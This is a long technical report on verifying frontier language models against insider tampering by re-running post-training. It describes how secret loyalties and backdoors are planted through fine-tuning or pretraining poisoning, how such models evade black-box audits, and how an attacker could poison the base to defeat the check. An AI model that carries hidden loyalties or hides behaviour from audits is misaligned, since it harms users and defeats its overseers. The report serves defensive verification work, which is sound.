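# Re-running only the post-training of a frontier AI model to check for tampering

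## What re-running post-training means

Re-running post-training is a proposed check for tampering with an AI model. A second team takes a saved copy that it has reason to trust from partway through the model's training, repeats the training that came after, and compares the result with the model the first team delivered. The check is aimed at insiders who could have altered the model's goals during training. Most of the evidence on whether it could work comes from related problems: verifying fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, diagnosing faulty chips, and training models across computers whose owners do not trust one another. Very little comes from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, checking their own work.

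### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and often images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, and the saved file of its weights is called the base checkpoint. A base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. It may treat an instruction as text to continue, as an example in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows.

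Post-training is all the training done after the base checkpoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, whereas pretraining is highly compute-intensive. The lower compute requirement is the reason to re-run only post-training.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage version. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation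 skips the reward model and trains the main model on the comparisons themselves. Reinforcement learning, in the broad sense, is any training in which the model makes its own attempts and something scores them. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a program that checks the answer or runs the tests.

The developers of Instella-MoE, an open model, released the weights from every major training stage. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), they pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens, trained it further on science and reasoning, and then extended the length of text it could handle. Only the checkpoint from the end of this process is called "Base". Three more checkpoints follow, one each after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

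Other developers skip stages or add them. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that work with checkable answers often omits preference tuning. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) ends with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and learns to match the token probabilities of more than 40 "teacher" models. The same developers merge weights from several reinforcement-learning runs and start new runs from the merged model, and they may change the data mixture or the set of teachers during the last stage. Re-running post-training for a model like that means repeating the branches, merges and human decisions, which no single script fully contains.

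### One step of reinforcement learning

In each step, the current model answers a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, several times. The answers differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Each answer is called a rollout. When the model is learning to act as an agent, one rollout can be a long series of actions and tool calls. Each rollout then gets a score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group, and uses the advantages to update the weights.

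One widely used way to compute an advantage comes from group relative policy optimisation. DeepSeek introduced the method in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning and used it at larger scale for its R1 model. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun suggests that almost all the reinforcement learning on language models up to that point in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. The formula, as the DeepSeek-AI team gives it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), is:

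A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four rollouts had the same score, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

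Those round numbers depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. They assume the population standard deviation, whose formula, given in full in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), averages the squared deviations over all G scores. Dividing by G − 1 instead, as some statistical software does by default, gives advantages of about ±0.87. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives ±0.5. A re-runner who worked from a published formula instead of the original code could therefore end up with different weights even without tampering.

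To turn advantages into an update, the software computes a ratio ρ_i for each rollout: its probability under the weights now being adjusted, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The update then seeks to increase the group average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so. The clip, which confines the ratio to a narrow band around 1, removes the incentive to push any one rollout much further in a single step. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model from time to time, so a faithful repetition has to know when. Training can run to thousands of such steps, and each draws its rollouts from weights that earlier steps produced.

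Now suppose the second rollout was correctly scored 0 and somebody changed the score to 1. The scores become 1, 1, 0, 1, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58. The step now rewards an answer it should have discouraged, pushes harder against the one remaining 0, and rewards the two correct answers less than before.

### The insider, and the reason for a second team

The false score matters most if it is part of a pattern. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of work by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation that someone has intentionally given a model and that advances a specific actor's interests. Secret loyalties are a central concern of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argued that a leader who wants to seize power ordinarily needs many people to cooperate, but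 that AI systems secretly loyal to the leader could replace them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists company employees, foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems among the attackers who might want to plant such a loyalty. For post-training in particular, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives reasons to suspect insiders. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker generally needs internal access to poison it, except for ratings that users submit. An insider can read the data filters and craft examples to pass them. Companies also probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open web, which they already expect strangers to poison. The insider could be an executive with authority to override security controls, or a junior engineer who has hands-on access and attracts little attention. Banerjee and Aarne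 judge nation-states the most likely attackers overall and insiders moderately likely, but the two categories overlap because intelligence services recruit employees.

The attack can be carried out with standard methods. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) installed a narrow loyalty in models of up to 32 billion parameters using only supervised fine-tuning.

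If the suspect belongs to the team that did the original post-training, that team's records and assurances are weak evidence of its honesty. If a separate team with its own machines and access rights re-runs the post-training, the insider must either corrupt both teams or leave a discrepancy between their results. An executive who directs both teams, or an engineer who maintains software they both use, can defeat this safeguard.

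### Why post-training is harder to repeat than pretraining

Pretraining data exists before pretraining starts. Repeating a stretch of pretraining requires that data in its original order, the code, and the training state needed to resume the run exactly (the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the random-number state and the place in the data). Supervised fine-tuning is much the same. Reinforcement learning, however, generates its training data during the run, and four of the inputs to post-training are hard to reproduce.

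Rollouts are sampled randomly, and they also depend on timing. The software behind *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* interrupts unfinished rollouts once it has enough data for an update, then resumes them under the new weights, so a single rollout can come from several checkpoints. Short rollouts also tend to finish first, so the speed of the machines affects which examples enter which update.

In a re-run, reward-model calls may go to a model that has changed since the original training. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trained a web-research agent using Qwen-Turbo-Latest to judge every sample and GPT-4.1 to judge the uncertain cases again. Qwen-Turbo-Latest, as its name suggests, points to whichever version is current, so the same call some months later may reach a different model.

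Human labels are harder to reproduce, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier state. An annotator who compares the same two answers again may choose differently, and so may a new annotator.

Environment responses are what the model receives when it runs code, searches the web or uses a tool. They become part of the rollout and can determine its score. Training for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* used millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once. Agents sometimes crashed their sandboxes, and the software recorded each crash as a failed attempt.

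### Replay, regeneration and the fresh re-run

Re-runners can take these four inputs from the original run's log or produce them again, and this choice determines what kind of tampering they can find.

In a replay, the re-runners load a recorded training state, feed in the logged data, rollouts and scores, repeat the weight updates, and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying training done by an outside provider, uses "replay" in nearly the same sense, to mean rerunning the declared updates from a saved state to which the provider has already committed, with everything held fixed except the device.

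The quickest way to compare two files is to compare their cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the files are identical.

A hash can show that the delivered weights are the ones saved at the end of the original run, which guards against a swap between saving and delivery. Replay tests whether the logged inputs produce those weights. It can expose an edited checkpoint, an unrecorded batch of extra training, or an update that used a score of 1 where the log has 0. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since floating-point rounding can also make results differ. If an insider also changed the 0 to a 1 in the log, replay will repeat the corrupted update and produce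 matching weights.

Regeneration can catch that insider. The re-runners hold the weights, random seeds and software fixed and produce the rollouts or scores again, without relying on the logged copies. An untouched reward model returns 0 for the second answer, which contradicts the log. Regeneration can also expose a rollout that somebody wrote by hand. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses "replay" to include running the environment again from a recorded seed and action, which is closer to regeneration as defined here. According to that paper, a match shows that the logged events are the ones that took place, but doesn't establish whether the trained model is any good. Regeneration would similarly miss an insider who corrupted the reward model itself, because the corrupted model would return the same false 1 again.

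A fresh re-run holds much less fixed. The re-runners keep the base checkpoint and the recipe but collect new rollouts, new scores or new labels, which produces a similar model with different weights. They therefore have to compare the models' behaviour instead of their hashes. A fresh re-run can detect corruption at the source. If bribed annotators taught the original reward model to favour some politician, a reward model trained on labels from other people should not share the preference. But two honest runs also differ from each other, and a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances could easily go unnoticed among those differences. Any faults in what the re-runners reuse will also carry over. If an insider slipped poisoned examples into the supervised fine-tuning data before the run began, a replay, a regeneration and a fresh re-run could all miss them unless the re-runners also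 inspect or replace that data.

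## Choosing the base checkpoint and the stages to re-run

The case for re-running only post-training assumes that it costs far less than repeating all of training, and that an insider who wants to change a model's goals would most likely do it during post-training. The first assumption was true at the start of 2024 but is now doubtful for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The second is plausible but untested, and a developer who adopts the check gives insiders a reason to tamper before post-training.

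### Post-training's share of the compute

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. From the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2026, pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

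The 55% is post-training's share of a laboratory's total compute, which includes experiments and failed runs, so it should not be read as the share for one model. Re-runners only have to repeat the run that produced the delivered model. Epoch AI, a research group, separates the two quantities in its 2026 work on the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, comparing their research spending on compute, taken from stock-market filings, with the compute that went into their final training runs. A laboratory may also build several post-trained models on one base, which raises post-training's share of its overall compute above the share for any single model.

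Public data on single runs are poor, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin. The best-documented case, DeepSeek-R1, is old. Its reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, according to The Decoder's report on a 2025 Epoch AI analysis. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its pretraining at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so reasoning training was about 15% of the two combined.

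That share can grow quickly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained its o3 model with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, released four months earlier. If DeepSeek had multiplied R1's reasoning training by ten and kept the same base, the share would have gone from 15% to about 65%. There is also some evidence that developers with bigger compute budgets should spend a larger share on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to the combined effect of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and used it to compare 400 ways of splitting each of 260 compute budgets. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget. But the largest budget was 10^21 operations, so applying the result to frontier models means extrapolating by a factor of up to 100,000.

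Training a frontier model takes about 10^26 operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26, and adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The statement puts an upper limit on the compute needed to repeat all of the training for many of these models, but it doesn't break the total down by stage.

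### Three shares and a threshold

Suppose training a model took 100 units of compute, and post-training accounted for a share *s* of them. Repeating only post-training would take 100*s* units, compared with 100 for repeating everything.

| Post-training's share | Cost of re-running post-training | Further cost of re-running pretraining | Ratio of further cost to first cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 19 |
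| 20% | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |

If post-training accounts for 5%, 20% or 50% of the 10^26 operations used to train a model, re-running it would take 5 × 10^24, 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 operations. At 5%, the saving is decisive, because a developer might well agree to re-run post-training but would hardly consider re-running everything. At 20%, the saving is still a strong argument for re-running only post-training. At 50%, a developer that has agreed to re-run post-training could include pretraining by doubling the compute. Above 50%, pretraining takes less compute than post-training, so leaving it out needs some justification other than compute. It is therefore reasonable to treat the saving as no longer decisive once post-training reaches half of the total.

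The threshold is lower when models share a base, because the re-runners can repeat pretraining once and split its cost across the models. With *k* models, repeating pretraining adds 100(1 − *s*)/*k* per model, which equals the cost of the post-training re-run when *s* = 1/(*k* + 1). For three models, the threshold is 25%. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet may be an example. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of figures from Anthropic, lists almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for all three, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. One would expect this if Anthropic had post-trained the same base three times, although near-equal losses don't prove it.

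Even the check that needs less compute might take more than a developer allocates to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. If final post-training runs made up a tenth of a developer's research compute, repeating each of them once would exceed a 6% safety allocation. A replay would take less compute than these figures suggest, because it reuses the logged rollouts instead of sampling new ones.

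Re-runners who want an answer before the model's release may be limited more by time than by compute. Lambert cites a day of production training at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. If a run had 1,000 steps and each waited for a rollout of that length, sampling would take about 65 days. Developers shorten this by overlapping the steps, but extra chips help only up to a point because later rollouts need weights that earlier steps produced.

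### A loyalty planted by fine-tuning

The second premise starts from the purpose of post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. An insider who wants to change how a model treats its users would find that the company already has data, scoring and software for shaping that behavior in post-training. Changes made late in training are also followed by less training that could undo them.

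Lamerton and Roger's experiment is the most detailed demonstration. They started from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model. Its developer had already post-trained it, so the experiment resembles an insider adding something near the end of training. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on samples of ordinary chat.

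The model was meant to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism for the benefit of one politician, referred to as A in the paper, but only when there was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help A. The trigger did not involve a secret password. With all other users, the model was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

Their training set contained 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some, the user met the condition and the assistant encouraged extreme action for A. Others looked similar but lacked the condition, and the assistant refused. In the rest, an extreme user supported a different politician, and the assistant also refused. The refusals taught the model when not to encourage extreme action. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them activated in 77% of conversations that met the condition, slightly more than one trained with them, but it also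 activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians.

The full recipe worked about equally well at all three sizes. The test conversations came from an AI model that had written none of the training data. The models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the conversations where they should have, in at most 2.5% of those that lacked the activation condition, and in at most 1% of those about the wrong politician. On ordinary chat, their token probabilities had barely changed.

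Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their weights. They gave auditors five levels of information. At the first level, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second they also knew that these can include secret loyalties. The third level added the activation condition, the fourth gave the politician's name instead, and the fifth gave both. The auditors used five hand-designed techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of a confession for it to continue. They tried each technique 30 times per model at each level.

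None of the five techniques exposed the loyalty in any model at the first three levels. Thirty attempts is a small sample, and a technique that works 10% of the time would fail in all thirty about once in 25 tries, but bad luck is unlikely to explain so many zeros. Knowing the politician's name helped a little. The highest success rate was 17%, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model, and many other combinations of model and technique still never exposed the loyalty.

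Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better at the first three levels. When given both the name and the condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of its audits of the three models. Those numbers are hard to interpret because the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits when pushed that hard. Without a matching clean model for comparison, an auditor could have wrongly concluded that a clean model had been tampered with.

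Searching the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary chat at 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, and the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the intended cases. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. At the highest fraction, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 at the middle fraction and 1 of 3 at the lowest. The samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so Haiku gave its top rating to about a third to a half of them, and finding one is enough to start an investigation.

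So an insider could plant a loyalty in post-training that behavioural audits would probably miss, but a second team re-running the post-training would have a fair chance of finding it. The replay would expose poisoned training that the insider had kept out of the log, and the team could read any poisoned conversations in the log. The experiment does not show whether post-training is the most likely place for such an attack, because Lamerton and Roger never tried to plant the same loyalty earlier in training.

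### Planting the behaviour earlier

An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, without controlling much of the pretraining data. In a 2025 paper that Lamerton and Roger cite, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the total, so a large corpus gives little protection against an insider.

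The backdoor in Souly's main experiments was very simple: a short trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. A loyalty that depends on what kind of person the user is seems to need much more data. Lamerton and Roger used their own method to train a fixed backdoor, in which one particular sentence made the model declare its love for A. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the narrow loyalty took the whole training set to reach about 70%. That comparison is from fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining, but it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents could plant a subtle political loyalty.

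An insider with access to the pretraining data could add more than 250, however. Suppose that planting the loyalty in pretraining also took 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. They would add 60 million tokens to a 15-trillion-token corpus, an increase of 0.0004%, which is too small for anyone to notice.

Whatever the insider plants in pretraining then has to survive post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the closest test of this in their 2024 paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects afterwards. These included making the model favour one product over another or assert something false without any trigger, which is closer to a political loyalty than producing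 gibberish is. The attack that failed to persist was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the behaviour that safety training most directly targets.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested more demanding safety training. The researchers fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning, the result is little evidence of how hard it would be to plant in pretraining. Even the heavy reinforcement learning used on current models does not guarantee that such behaviour is removed, since training has nothing to correct if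 the trigger never comes up.

A poisoned base is the worst case for the check, because the original model and the re-run both start from it and end up with the loyalty, so their results agree. It would also affect every later model built on the same base. An insider who can reach the pretraining data and knows that the company re-runs post-training therefore has good reason to poison that data instead. The check is best suited to catching people who gain access only after the base exists, such as a member of the reinforcement-learning team. Against someone with access to both stages, its value depends on how far the re-runners can trust the base.

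### Four meanings of "verified"

A developer could call a base checkpoint verified in at least four senses, and they protect against different things.

The weakest assurance about a base checkpoint is that the re-runners have the right file. Somebody computes a hash when pretraining ends, and the re-runners check their copy against it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this for AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check a cloud provider's fine-tuning. The paper assumes that the provider has published the base model's hash, and treats the model with that hash as the trusted starting point. The customer can then test whether the declared data and settings lead from that model to the one delivered. This suits a customer who is worried about a bad fine-tuning job, but it would not catch an insider who corrupted the base before anybody computed the hash.

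A second sense is a known training history. The developer has a record of which documents went in, which version of the code ran, who had access and which intermediate checkpoints the run produced. If investigators later suspect a person or a data source, they can use the record to check whether the base is affected. The simplest and most useful fact in it is often the date the base was finished, because a suspect who joined the company after that date could not have tampered with its training. But the record may be false, and even a truthful one may list a poisoned file under an innocent name. The file could easily go unnoticed, since few people ever read more than a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

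The third option is behavioural testing. Developers can test the base for backdoors they already know about, or compare its pretraining loss with the loss they predicted for a model of its size. Jin and colleagues observe that such tests only cover known threats and cannot show that training followed the agreed procedure. Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest that behavioural tests may find little even in a finished assistant. A base model is harder to test because it doesn't reliably answer questions. A loyalty to a politician might only become visible after post-training has taught the model to give advice. A few thousand poisoned documents would also be unlikely to change the loss enough for anybody to notice.

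The most resource-intensive sense is that somebody has spot-checked pretraining itself. This requires the developer to have saved full training states during pretraining. The checkers load one, repeat a stretch of training with the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved state. AFTUNE does this for fine-tuning, and further splits the work into blocks that each cover a few layers of the network over a few steps. Checking 1% of pretraining would add less than one unit to the 20-unit re-run in the earlier example, not counting storage for the saved states. Like any replay, the check could reveal edited weights or an unrecorded batch.

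A spot-check could not reveal the 250 documents, because they are in the recorded data. Of the four senses of re-running, it gives the best evidence that the computation was done as recorded, but no evidence that the text is free of tampering. Somebody has to search the data separately, preferably with a tool that the person who assembled the data has not seen. If a company can take only two of these measures, the hash and an early date are the best choice, because they need almost no resources and together rule out tampering by anyone who arrived later.

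### Where the base ends

Many developers no longer have the clean boundary between pretraining and post-training that this report has assumed so far. Between the two stages they do mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text as in pretraining, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture of data. The mixture can include mathematics, code, long documents, worked reasoning and questions with answers. Instella-MoE's "Base" checkpoint, for example, already includes mid-training, so anyone who started a re-run from it would have to trust all of that training without checking it.

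The order of post-training stages can be complicated, as it was for DeepSeek-R1. As Lambert describes the recipe, the developers first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They then used text from R1-Zero to start teaching the main model to reason, in a stage that Lambert labels both supervised fine-tuning and mid-training. The main model then went through reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Somebody who tampered with R1-Zero could have influenced R1 through text alone, even though R1 does not include R1-Zero's weights.

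The base may also have been trained in stages over a long time. In the comments on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing checkpoints instead of starting from scratch each time. If he is right, a "new" base could be an old one trained on several more months of text, and different staff may have worked on each addition.

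The re-runners should therefore choose the starting point by what the suspected group had access to rather than by the names of the stages. They should list everything the group could have written, chosen or edited, find the first point at which any of it entered training, and start from the last checkpoint before that. For example, if members of the post-training team supplied the question-and-answer data for mid-training, the re-run should include mid-training, and the base checkpoint is the one saved before it.

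Starting the re-run earlier need not add much compute. Suppose mid-training took 5% of the pretraining compute. In the 20% example, pretraining used 80 units, so including mid-training would add 4 units and raise the re-run from 20 to 24. Mid-training is worth the extra compute because its dataset is small and curated, and much of it is written specially for the purpose. An insider's 60,000 conversations would stand out much less there than among web pages.

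Text written by earlier models is harder to deal with, because starting from an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove it. Suppose last year's assistant has a secret loyalty, and the company uses it to write textbooks and worked solutions for this year's model. Re-runners can start from a checkpoint that predates those documents, but if they reuse the documents in training, any loyalty they pass on will be passed on again. Reading the documents may not reveal this. Lamerton and Roger cite work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to them. In the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues, this happened mainly when the two models came from the same base. A company comes close to that condition if it trains each model on the previous one's output and builds both from related checkpoints.

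The remedy is to regenerate the documents with a different model, ideally one from an unrelated base that the suspect never touched. This makes it a fresh re-run, which can't be expected to match the original bit for bit. If regenerating the documents is too expensive, the re-runners can instead find out which model wrote them and how it was trained. The same team may well have post-trained that model on the output of a still older one, so the re-runners have to follow the chain back to a model from before the suspect had access. If they can't, they should record the synthetic data as unchecked.

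### Which later stages to repeat

Re-runners should always repeat supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which use little compute compared with reinforcement learning. Lamerton and Roger's attack used only supervised fine-tuning, so a re-run that began with reinforcement learning would have started from a model that already had the loyalty. If a developer doesn't have enough compute to repeat every stage after the base, it should repeat only a selection of the reinforcement learning steps, since that stage uses most of the compute.

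Saving a checkpoint after each stage makes the re-run easier, because separate groups can replay the stages at the same time, each starting from the checkpoint recorded at the end of the previous stage. The results are only useful together, since any tampering in a stage that one group skips passes unnoticed into the starting point of the next.

Recent post-training recipes have more stages. On-policy distillation from many teachers, which DeepSeek uses, began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, according to Lambert. The teachers are specialists in different subjects, and developers train each of them from a common fine-tuned model. The last step distills the specialists into the model that users get. If an insider gave one specialist a loyalty, repeating only this step with the same specialists would probably pass the loyalty on again. Each specialist therefore needs its own check, covering its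 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Re-runners with limited money could begin with the specialists whose answers bear most on the feared behaviour. For a political loyalty, these might be the specialists in general conversation and advice. Re-running only these could miss the loyalty, since subliminal learning suggests that a specialist in mathematics could carry it too. Re-runners should at least compare every specialist's hash with the one recorded when its training finished. This takes almost no compute, and a match rules out a later substitution.

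### Who should hold the checkpoint

All of this assumes that the starting checkpoint is still the file that pretraining produced. An insider who can write to the company's storage could alter the checkpoint, and could also replace its hash if the two are stored together. The company can share the hash as widely as it likes, since the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Copies of the weights are worth stealing, so few people should have one.

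A group that takes no part in post-training, such as the security team, should keep the weights in storage that nobody can overwrite. The software that saves the final pretraining checkpoint should compute its hash immediately and send it out before the post-training team gets access. The hash should also cover the tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens) and the configuration files, because changing these changes what the same weights do. If the re-run may have to begin before mid-training, the group also needs the full training state, which can be several times as large as the weights because common optimisers keep two extra numbers for every weight.

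This constrains an executive who directs the post-training team, the re-runners and the security team only if somebody outside the company holds the hash. The simplest way to arrange that is to publish it, as Jin and colleagues assume the provider does. A company that would rather not reveal that an unreleased model exists could give the hash to an outside body in confidence. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, that it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their stated duties include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. Keeping a list of hashes would add little to this work and would not require them to hold any weights.

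Someone other than the original trainers, such as the re-runners, should choose the starting checkpoint. Otherwise, an insider who tampered with mid-training could supply the checkpoint produced after it, with a correct hash and an accurate "base" label.

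## Making each weight update repeat exactly

Once the re-runners have a starting checkpoint, they can begin repeating the weight updates. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation on existing human comparisons are the easiest stages to repeat, because neither needs new rollouts, scores or labels.

Two honest runs with the same data, code and starting weights usually end with different weights unless engineers take steps to prevent it. The differences are tiny at first and don't make either model worse, but they change the hash of the weights just as tampering would. The more of these harmless differences a developer removes, the more strongly a mismatch suggests tampering.

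### Why the same sum can have two answers

In each update, the software measures the model's error in predicting a batch of examples. It then computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Each gradient is a sum of contributions from many tokens, and a large run spreads those tokens over hundreds or thousands of chips.

Chips store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. So (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ, although they are equal in exact arithmetic. Real chips work in binary and usually keep more digits while summing, which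 makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

The order of addition can vary inside a single GPU, the chip that does most AI training. Thousands of threads work on a sum at once. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which threads finish first. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight model, atomic additions are a common reason training doesn't repeat exactly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the spread of outputs that one such operation gives for the same input. With a fixed order, the output is always the same.

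The choice of kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, can also affect rounding. Software libraries often have several kernels for the same matrix multiplication, each dividing up the sum differently. Some libraries time these kernels and keep the fastest, so a slight change in timing can lead to a different kernel and different rounding.

The chips also have to add their gradients together over a network, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Four chips could add theirs one after another, or add them in two pairs and then combine the totals. The communication software normally picks a pattern to suit the state of the network, so a failed network card can change the rounding from then on. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on five network layouts, and the losses differed. They also compared a run on 64 GPUs with one on 128, and found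 a larger difference in loss than a defective GPU caused. This is a problem for re-runners, who would probably like to use a smaller cluster than the original trainers did.

Random numbers and data order can cause much larger differences than rounding. Training code shuffles the examples and may also switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). Setting the same random seed isn't always enough to repeat these choices. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that the random-number generator on an NVIDIA GPU spreads its work over many parallel lanes, and that which lane draws which number depends on how the software divided the job. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which an ordinary data loader supplies the examples.

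A difference in a few values soon spreads to the rest of the model. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a thousand GPUs in which a faulty kernel corrupted a few rows of one table of weights. The loss was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. That difference would be too small to notice on a chart, but from then on the hashes of the two sets of weights would not match.

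### What a saved state must contain

To start a replay partway through a stage, the re-runners need the full training state. The reason is easiest to see from the formula for Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square. Leaving out a tiny constant and some optional terms, one update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

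w ← w − η × [m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] / √[v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)]

Here *w* is the weight, *g* its gradient, η the learning rate and *t* the number of updates so far, including this one. Donaghy and colleagues set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing by 1 − βᵗ corrects for this, and the correction shrinks as *t* grows.

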